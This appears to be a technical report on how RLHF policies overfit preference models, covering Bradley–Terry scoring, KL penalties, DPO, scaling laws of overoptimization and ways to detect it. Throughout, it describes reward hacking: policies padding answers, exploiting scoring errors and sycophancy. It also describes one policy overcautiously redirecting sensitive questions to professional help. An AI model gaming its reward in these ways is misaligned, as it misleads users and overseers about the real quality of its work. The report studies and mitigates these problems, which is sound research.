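# Varied raters and KL penalties as partial remedies for overfitting to human preference models

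## How a model trained on human preferences comes to exploit its preference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. It suits tasks where a good answer is hard to specify but easy to recognize. For example, few people could write down what makes a summary helpful, but most can pick the better of two. The method became widely known with ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts it as one of three main tools that developers now use after a model's initial training on large quantities of text, along with fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning against automatic checks, such as checking the result of a calculation. Preference training remains the usual tool for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or helpfulness.

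People cannot rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a second model to predict their ratings and use its predictions instead. Those predictions contain mistakes, and training tends to steer the first model towards answers that the second one overrates. Two common precautions are to penalize the first model for moving far from its starting point and to collect ratings from a varied group of people. How much each precaution helps depends on the kind of mistake.

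### From comparisons to scores

Training on human preferences starts with a model that can already follow instructions. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of judgments by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions can change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. The label records this choice but not the reason for it. The winning answer was more up to date, but it was also longer and more cautious, and only a large collection of such labels can show which of these differences raters cared about.

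Developers then fit a preference model (most papers call it a reward model) to the comparisons. It is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score $r(x, y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices. If $y_w$ is the response that won the comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost, the predicted probability of that outcome is

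$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Fitting means choosing the model's parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing the average over all comparisons of the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the preference model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers the Ramaphosa answer is σ(1) = 0.73. The rater did choose it, so the loss on this comparison is 0.31. If the rater had chosen the Zuma answer, the loss would have been 1.31, and the correction to the score difference would have been nearly three times as strong. Adding ten points to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss, so a score has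 meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

A score difference reflects what share of raters preferred an answer, not how strongly they preferred it. If 73 of 100 raters prefer one answer, the score difference that best fits their votes is about 1, whether they found it slightly better or vastly better. The basic formula also treats all raters as if they shared one set of preferences. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring real differences between raters can bias the scores and produce a model poorly suited to the population it is meant to serve.

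### Training the policy

The language model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. At each step, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers want to improve the true quality of responses, but they cannot observe it directly at this scale, so they use the score as a proxy.

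Most training runs also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood before preference training. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance. For a given prompt,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The distance is zero when the two distributions agree exactly.

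Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a short one and a padded one, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives the padded response 0.9 and the short one 0.1. The KL distance is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. If the reference model had instead given the padded response a probability of only 0.01, a policy that raised this to 0.5 would already be 1.61 nats away. Making a rare response common increases the KL distance far more than making a common response more common, and the penalty relies on this property. The distance does not depend on the quality of the responses, so the penalty would be just as large if the rare response were the better one.

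Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches a similar result without a separate preference model. It uses a mathematical fact about training with a KL penalty: the ideal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Read backwards, this means that any policy implies a set of scores, namely β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities and the reference model's. The rescaling constant is the same for all responses to a prompt and cancels when two of them are compared. DPO puts the implied scores into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy on the raters' comparisons directly, by minimizing

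$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

DPO is simpler to run because it needs no separate preference model, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumptions. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), policies trained with DPO also deteriorate when they move far from the reference model.

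### Overoptimization and reward hacking

A preference model can be accurate on average and still be a poor target for optimization. Suppose a preference model scores ninety-nine of a hundred equally good responses to a prompt correctly and gives the last one three points too many. Its average error is only 0.03 points, but a policy trained to maximize the score will move towards the overrated response, where the error is 3 points. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that good accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough, because the error that matters is the error on the responses that optimization selects.

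Reward hacking means raising the proxy score, the score the preference model assigns, by exploiting that model's errors. Overoptimization is further training that raises the proxy score while true quality falls. The two often occur together, but a policy that gains some of its score from errors and some from real improvement can still end up better overall.

Padding answers is the best-documented example. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, against a public preference model. On the benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto, its average answer grew from 1,171 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 2,343, and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. The researchers then repeated the training with each preference score scaled down according to the answer's length relative to other answers to the same prompt. This version scored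 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, so the improvement did not require the extra length.

The result for the smaller Qwen3-4B was less clear. Ordinary training raised its Arena-Hard-Auto score from 66.6 to 85.8 but lowered its AlpacaEval score from 40.1 to 33.9, and its AlpacaEval answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens. The lower AlpacaEval score looks like overoptimization, although training looks successful if judged by Arena-Hard-Auto alone. Both benchmarks use a language model as judge, so neither measures true quality directly.

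Earlier work suggests that padding can account for a large share of the gain in preference score. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of comparisons. They grouped answers from before and after training into bands of similar length and measured how much the score improved within each band. Improvement within bands made up only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, a set of human judgments of long answers to questions, compared with 27% on a set of multi-turn conversations and 53% on technical questions. They also trained a policy without the preference model, rewarding it only for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, simulated raters preferred this policy's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, against 58% for ordinary training. The models are old and small, and the simulated raters may themselves have favoured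 length, so these percentages are not reliable estimates for current systems.

### Three kinds of error

It helps to ask where a wrong score comes from. For any response, the gap between proxy score and true quality is the sum of three smaller gaps:

- the proxy score minus the score that the sampled raters' own judgment would justify;
- the sampled raters' judgment minus that of the population the model is meant to serve;
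- that population's judgment minus true quality.

This report calls the main problems in the three gaps unfamiliar-response error, pool error and shared error. It uses its own division because the two precautions act on different gaps. Published accounts divide the subject differently. Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking by what the policy exploits, from surface features of the text up to the software that runs the tests. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by limited sampling, by a shift in the reward, and by the way software estimates and clips the KL penalty.

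**Unfamiliar-response error** is a wrong score on a response unlike those in the preference model's training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how it grows during training. The preference model is a best fit to responses from the policy as it stood when raters made their comparisons. As the policy changes, it produces different responses, for which a different fit would be best. If the preference model cannot represent human judgment perfectly, even unlimited comparisons of the old responses will not close the gap. A straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve has the same trouble further along, however many points one adds to the original stretch. (The preference model also makes ordinary fitting errors on familiar responses, but there more data does help.)

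The KL penalty is meant to reduce this kind of error by keeping the policy close to the reference model. If raters compared responses from that model or a similar one, the policy will then mostly produce responses like those they judged.

**Pool error** is the gap between what the sampled raters prefer and what the intended population prefers. Suppose 80% of the raters like brief answers to some type of question, while the population is evenly split. The best-fitting score difference is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points in favour of brevity, but the population's votes would give zero. More labels from the same raters only make the estimate of 1.4 more precise. The KL penalty does not correct the error either, because the score is wrong even on familiar responses. Recruiting varied raters reduces pool error to the extent that the new raters bring the sample's preferences closer to the population's.

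**Shared error** is a mistake or bias that nearly all raters have. One likely example is a preference for fluent, confident answers that are false, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the common sources of error in comparison data. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, may be another. Neither varied raters nor a KL penalty is aimed at shared error. A rater from a new country who also trusts confident prose adds more comparisons with the same mistake. Whether shared error exists at all depends on what true quality means. If it means whatever the population prefers, there is no shared error by definition, but hardly anyone would accept that definition for questions of fact.

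In a hypothetical example of how the gaps add up, a preference model rates a padded answer 2.0 points above a short one. The sampled raters would put it only 0.8 points higher, the whole population would put it 0.3 points higher, and it is actually 0.2 points worse. Of the total error of 2.2 points, 1.2 comes from the preference model's fit, 0.5 from the choice of raters, and 0.5 from a bias the whole population shares. A perfectly representative pool of raters would still leave an error of 1.7 points.

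In real data the kinds overlap and can be hard to separate, as the example of length shows. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues found that raters had chosen the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet the preference model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The raters' mild tendency to choose longer answers may have been partly justified, since longer answers can contain more information, but it became a strong tendency in the model. In the conversation data, the labels came from an automatic procedure instead of human raters, and scores still correlated with length at 0.67. Balancing that dataset so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones lowered the correlation only to 0.62.

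Preference models can also be biased towards short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five preference models on school mathematics problems and found that four were less accurate when the correct solution was the verbose one. One of the four picked the correct solution 81% of the time when it was concise and 56% when it was verbose. The fifth, an older model, had a strong bias towards verbose solutions. Such large differences between preference models suggest that raters are only part of the cause.

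The same overlap limits what one can infer when a precaution seems to work. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the strength of the KL penalty on WebGPT, the average answer fell from 230 tokens to 120, close to the starting model's 100. The gain in preference score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.20, and about 85% of the remaining gain still came from length. The stronger penalty had limited how much the policy padded its answers, but the preference model still gave padded answers higher scores.

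## Measuring overfitting before choosing a remedy

Before deciding whether to strengthen the KL penalty, collect more comparisons or stop, a developer needs to know roughly how much of a rise in proxy score is real improvement. Asking people to judge the policy's answers throughout training would settle much of this, but estimating a preference rate accurately takes many judgments, and tracking how it changes takes more. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large preference model, which let them measure quality as often as they liked. Later studies of overoptimization often copy their design.

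### A large model in place of raters

Gao and colleagues took a 6-billion-parameter preference model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, treated its scores as true quality, and called it the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the winner. They trained proxy preference models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

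They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's parameters alone: it draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger selection, for errors as well as for quality. The usual formula for the KL distance between best-of-n answers and ordinary ones is

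$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which gives 0 nats for n = 1, 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

With both methods the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL distance, Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

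Here R is the gain over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficient α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors eat into the improvement. Both differ between the two methods and from one preference model to another. (This β is not the penalty coefficient.)

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right at the very start of training, but they kept it because a version with a finite slope there extrapolated worse.

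### Where quality peaks

The formulas give the peak by elementary calculus. For best-of-n the derivative is α − 2βd, which is zero at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad \text{where} \qquad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

Quality returns to its starting level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL at the peak. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or a KL of 6.25 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 1,400. Quality returns to zero at 25 nats, but by the formula that would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. At n = 60,000, quality would still be 1.16. With coefficients like these, best-of-n sampling past the peak wastes a lot of computation but loses little of the gain.

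For reinforcement learning the derivative is α − β − β log d. The peak is at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad \text{where} \qquad R = \beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1},$$

and quality returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL distance of the peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, it peaks at 1.79 at 20 nats and reaches zero at 148. No sampling cost stands in the way here, since the policy drifts further with every training step.

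The exponential also makes the peak hard to forecast. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.36 moves the peak from 20 nats to 35, while the same 10% change in the best-of-n example moves it only from 6.25 nats to 7.7. A forecast from a reinforcement-learning curve fitted to the early part of a run will therefore be rough at best, so a developer should keep measuring as the run continues.

Why quality should fall at all, instead of levelling off, is less obvious than it looks. Suppose the proxy score were true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Selecting responses with high proxy scores would then select partly for noise, and the expected gain in quality would be a fixed share of the gain in proxy score:

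$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the noise had a third of the variance of true quality, three quarters of the gain in proxy score would be real, no matter how hard one optimized. True quality would rise less than the proxy score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline in true quality, and the coefficient β, to error on unfamiliar responses, which grows as optimization proceeds.

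### What moves the peak

Larger preference models were harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning, as the preference model grew, α stayed nearly constant and β fell steadily, so the peak came later and was higher.

More comparisons helped too, though the coefficients followed no clean formula. Below about 2,000 comparisons, preference models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data did not make up for a shortage. One pass over 2,000 comparisons left the loss on held-out pairs at 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 left it at 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it down to 0.655. (Pure guessing gives 0.693.)

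Policy size had less effect on overfitting than one might expect, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which is too few to establish a trend. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from training, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

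Their most awkward result for anyone who relies on a KL penalty is that the gold score depended only on a policy's KL distance from its starting point, whatever the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner and at a shorter distance, much like stopping training early. At a given distance, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so the gap between them was wider with the penalty than without.

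"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. Gao and colleagues mostly used PPO's defaults, and PPO already limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent self. That limit slowed the growth of the KL distance, and they could not explain why it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did. Lambert's textbook states the opposite, that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, but cites no experiment. The measurements by Gao and colleagues are stronger evidence, though only for the one set-up they tested. If they hold elsewhere, a penalty can keep a policy from going far past its peak but cannot raise the peak, and a developer still has to find the peak.

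### Why KL distance cannot compare methods

KL distance measures the amount of optimization reasonably well within one method and set-up, but not across methods. A policy at 8 nats is not necessarily safer than one at 40 if different methods produced them. Best-of-n picks among answers the starting model already gives, and its KL distance grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and without a penalty the distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve quality and to damage it. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

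KL distance does not measure quality. A policy that switched from British to American spelling could move many nats without getting better or worse, and a small, targeted change can do a lot of harm while adding little KL. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a possible example in a model trained by reinforcement learning on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 and its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the logged KL distance stayed below 0.01. The test set is small, but accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower after training than before. Training software may log KL per token instead of per response, so one should check the unit before comparing this figure with the distances above.

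*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the best-of-n formula gives an upper bound on the KL distance, although many papers had assumed it was exact. If a prompt has only two possible answers, each with a probability of one half, the true distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below one, which is usually true for long free-form answers but often false for short ones.

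### Later tests of the laws

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score with open models. They used a gold model of 7 billion parameters, proxies of 70 and 160 million, and a policy of 410 million trained with PPO and a very small KL penalty. In the first round, the gold score dropped below its starting level beyond about 200 nats. They then labelled responses from the trained policy with the gold model, retrained the proxy and repeated the process for four rounds. The gap between proxy and gold narrowed, but most of the benefit came in the first three rounds.

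Gao and colleagues had predicted something like this. Their formula implies that covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a fresh preference model each time, yields an extra gain of βd log k, so each additional round adds less than the one before. The prediction matches only loosely because Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting each round from the original policy, which the formula does not assume. When they instead continued from the last policy, using a sample of the accumulated comparisons, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. An overoptimized policy can be hard to repair, so it is worth saving checkpoints and measuring overfitting early.

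Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied a formula for the part Gao and colleagues had left open, the effect of data. In a simplified model with normally distributed quality, they proved that no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K the KL distance the policy may use, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The idea behind the second term is simple. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and carry no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2M, and the best of m random draws from a normal distribution improves only with the square root of log m. Once K exceeds the second term, moving further from the reference model brings nothing. A hundred times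 more comparisons would therefore justify only about 4.6 extra nats.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M, as predicted, though plain log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. They tested best-of-n and an idealized version of KL-penalized training that reweights a fixed set of sampled answers. They did not train a policy with reinforcement learning or use human labels, so a developer running PPO should take away the slow growth with data, not the figure in nats.

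The pattern also appears outside RLHF proper, as Wang and colleagues note for DPO. *RePO* (2025), which studies a variant of preference training without a reference model, fits the formula of Gao and colleagues using GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold scores and the policy's average preference margin in place of KL distance. Fitting a flexible curve to results after the fact is much weaker evidence than predicting them, but the fit does suggest that the general shape is common.

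In all these experiments, the gold model defines true quality, so its mistakes count as correct. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their own work. One of their sample prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer selected with n = 10 was a sponge, which got a gold score of 0.48. The answer selected with n = 30,000 was a rambling sentence about potholes, which got 0.55, though a person would surely have preferred the sponge. Since one judge both labels the data and defines the truth, pool error and shared error are zero by construction, and the laws describe only how a proxy departs from the judge it imitates.

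### Checks on a real training run

A developer who is training on human comparisons has no gold model, and has to find other evidence.

To measure overfitting, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split the comparisons collected for an Anthropic assistant in half and trained a preference model on each half. They optimized policies against one model and scored the results with the other. In every run, the two scores agreed closely at first but later separated, with the model used only for scoring giving the lower score. Lambert puts the separation at about 150,000 training samples in the run he reproduces. Larger preference models were more robust to this overfitting.

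This check needs no new labels. It detects errors that depend on which comparisons happened to fall into the training half. It misses any error both models make, and they have a lot in common: the same raters, the same kinds of responses and usually the same pretrained model underneath. Bai and colleagues call their own experiments inconclusive for this reason. A widening gap is therefore good evidence of a problem, while continued agreement is only mild reassurance. Nor does a gap show that quality is falling, since ordinary noise produces one while quality still improves. The check also leaves less data for the model used in training. Holding out less than half reduces that cost, but the experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest that a second model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons would be nearly useless. (Developers can also build several preference models into the training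 objective, which turns the check into a remedy.)

It helps to measure overfitting separately for different kinds of prompts. At an earlier stage of the same project, many policies answered any remotely sensitive question by urging the user to seek professional help. When Bai and colleagues separated the scores, they found that harmlessness scores were at the extreme upper end of the range in the comparison data, where the preference model had seen few examples, while helpfulness scores were still well inside that range. The policy was overoptimized for harmlessness and probably undertrained on helpfulness, which an overall average would have hidden.

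A more direct test is to save checkpoints during training and have people compare their answers. If the preference model scores a later checkpoint one point higher on typical prompts, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that raters will prefer it about 73% of the time. If they prefer it only 55% of the time, much of the gain is illusory, and if they prefer it less than 50% of the time, the policy has got worse. Bai and colleagues ran such comparisons and found that crowdworkers thought the models had improved a great deal, but the results did not match the preference model's predictions. They traced a significant part of the mismatch to the change in the responses.

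Fresh comparisons detect unfamiliar-response error well, because people judge the answers the policy now gives. Their main drawback is cost, which rises when judgments are noisy. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, researchers and crowdworkers in Bai and colleagues' study agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. If a careful judge would prefer the new checkpoint 60% of the time, and crowdworkers match this judge's choice 63% of the time regardless of which answer is better, they will choose the new checkpoint in 0.6 × 0.63 + 0.4 × 0.37 = 52.6% of cases. This reduces the margin over an even split from 10 percentage points to 2.6. About 100 comparisons would put the careful judge's result two standard errors above an even split, but the crowdworkers would need about 1,500. Small checks at each checkpoint can therefore detect a collapse in quality, but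 they will probably miss the point where quality peaks.

Because of this cost, some researchers look for automatic signals of when to stop training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a statistic for detecting reward hacking. Stopping a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's training when the statistic indicated hacking produced answers that GPT-4 judged better than those from training with a KL penalty. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes using scores on separate evaluation tasks to decide when to stop. In simulation, 98% of the runs it flagged were overoptimized, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of healthy runs, but it had not yet been tested on real training runs. A stopping rule shares any flaws in the evaluation behind it, so if GPT-4 or the evaluation tasks reward padding, the rule will too.

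**Raters kept out of training.** A developer can test for pool error by keeping all of some raters' judgments out of the preference model's training data, then checking how well the model predicts those raters' choices. The two checks above give little information about pool error if the same people supply all the judgments, because splitting comparisons at random puts every rater's taste into both halves.

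The errors this test can detect depend on where the withheld raters come from. In the earlier example, 80% of raters in the pool prefer brief answers while the population is evenly split. If the withheld raters come from the same pool, about 80% of them will also choose the brief answer, and the preference model will look accurate. The test will then detect only overfitting to the habits of individual raters, which matters most when a few people supplied much of the data. If the withheld raters are a representative sample of the population, only about half will choose the brief answer, and the test will expose the model's error.

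The best time for this comparison is before training the policy, on responses like those in the original data. The preference model was trained on similar responses, so if it predicts the original raters much better than the withheld raters, the choice of raters is probably the reason. Later in training, withheld raters may also disagree with the preference model because the responses are unfamiliar to it. Separating the two causes requires the original raters to judge the same responses. A small group of raters can reveal a large difference in taste, but not a minority view that only one or two of its members hold.

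Raters whose judgments were withheld from training cannot reveal an error that all raters make, because they make it too. To find such an error, a developer has to compare answers with something other than opinion, for example by checking the answers' factual claims against reliable sources.

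## Setting a KL penalty

Once measurements show roughly where a policy's quality peaks, a developer can choose the penalty coefficient β to keep the policy from going far past that point. If β is too large, the policy barely improves, and if it is too small, the policy behaves much as it would without a penalty.

### What a penalized policy converges to

For a given prompt $x$, training with a KL penalty maximizes

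$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the expected proxy score. The second subtracts β points for every nat of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model.

The best policy has an exact formula, the one that DPO relies on. Since the KL distance is itself an average over the policy's responses, both terms fit into one expectation:

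$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values need not add up to one. Dividing by their sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

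The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. Lambert gives the same derivation in smaller steps.

According to the formula, raising a response's score by β multiplies its probability relative to the other responses by e, or about 2.7. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β. A value of β copied from a published recipe is therefore of little use unless the new preference model's scores are spread as widely as those of the model used in the recipe.

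*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and π\* as the posterior. Under this interpretation, choosing a smaller β means trusting the preference model more, so its scores count as stronger evidence and can move the posterior further from the prior.

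They also point out that without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if the preference model is perfect. So besides any protection against reward hacking, the penalty preserves some of the reference model's variety. The Bayesian reading also helps by separating two ways training can fail. The target π\* may be bad because the scores are wrong, or the target may be good but training may not reach it. More training helps only in the second case.

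Korbak and colleagues admit that their account gives little guidance on choosing hyperparameters. It also doesn't explain why, in the experiments by Bai and colleagues, the expected score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL distance throughout training. This relation does hold in a simple case, at least for fully trained policies. If the scores of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β gains σ²/β points at a distance of σ²/(2β²) nats, so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the distance.

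### An example with three responses

Suppose the reference model gives one of three responses to a prompt. A good one has probability 0.300, a proxy score of 2 and a true quality of 2. A bland one has probability 0.699, with a score and quality of 1. The third exploits an error in the preference model: its probability is only 0.001, but its score is 6 and its true quality is −3. The formula gives these optimal policies:

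| | Reference model | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of good response | 0.300 | 0.410 | 0.490 | 0.089 |
| Probability of bland response | 0.699 | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.028 |
| Probability of exploiting response | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.089 | 0.883 |
| Mean proxy score | 1.31 | 1.46 | 1.94 | 5.50 |
| Mean true quality | 1.30 | 1.37 | 1.13 | −2.44 |
| KL distance (nats) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 5.79 |

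At β = 2 the policy is slightly better than the reference model and close to the best that any β achieves, which comes at about β = 1.8. At β = 1 the good response is more common still, but the exploiting one appears 9% of the time and lowers average quality by more than the good one raises it. At β = 0.5 the exploiting response dominates. The mean proxy score keeps rising as β falls, and it rises most where quality collapses.

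The collapse is sudden because β is in an exponent. The exploiting response starts out 699 times rarer than the bland one, and its five-point advantage multiplies its relative probability by $e^{5/\beta}$. This factor is 12 at β = 2, 148 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.5. The exploiting response becomes more likely than the bland one when β falls below 5/ln(699), or 0.76. If it had started out ten times rarer, the threshold would be 0.56, so rarity gives only limited protection against a large error in the score.

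A real policy also has to generate the exploiting response before training can reinforce it. If that response has a probability of 0.001, this may take a while, and the run can look stable until then.

### Choosing the reference model

Lambert notes that the reference model can be an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint instead of the model from which preference training starts. The optimal policy only reweights the reference model's responses, so flaws in the reference model carry over, and fixing them can improve true quality more than tuning the penalty. In the example, suppose that better fine-tuning before preference training had cut the exploiting response's probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 and moved the difference to the bland one. Mean true quality at β = 1 would then be 1.49 instead of 1.13, higher than any β achieves with the original reference model.

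The penalty also compares the two models only on the training prompts, so abilities that these prompts do not exercise can still deteriorate. InstructGPT's scores on public language benchmarks fell during RLHF. To counter this, OpenAI added a term to the objective that rewarded the policy for predicting pretraining text well.

### A penalty, a cap or a moving β

Instead of penalizing distance, a developer can cap it and look for the best score within the cap. For a single prompt, the two approaches lead to the same policies. In the example, the best policy within 0.43 nats is the optimal policy for β = 1. With many prompts they differ, because a single β lets the policy move further on prompts where moving raises the score more, whereas a separate cap for each prompt does not.

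A cap on KL distance means the same thing whatever the scale of the scores. It is also safer where the optimal policy changes abruptly with β. In the example, KL distance grows from 0.43 to 5.79 nats as β falls from 1 to 0.5, so setting β slightly too low can greatly reduce true quality. With a cap of 1 nat, mean true quality would fall to about 0.7 at worst.

The simplest way to cap the KL divergence is to stop training when it reaches a chosen value. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) expresses doubt that the Bayesian result formally holds for a run that stops early, since the formula for π\* describes the policy a penalized run reaches at convergence.

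Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI combined a penalty with a target distance in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Their controller compares the measured KL distance with the target after each update and adjusts β:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t).$$

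If the policy is 20% or more beyond the target, β rises by 2% per update, a rate that doubles it in 35 updates. If the policy is short of the target, β falls.

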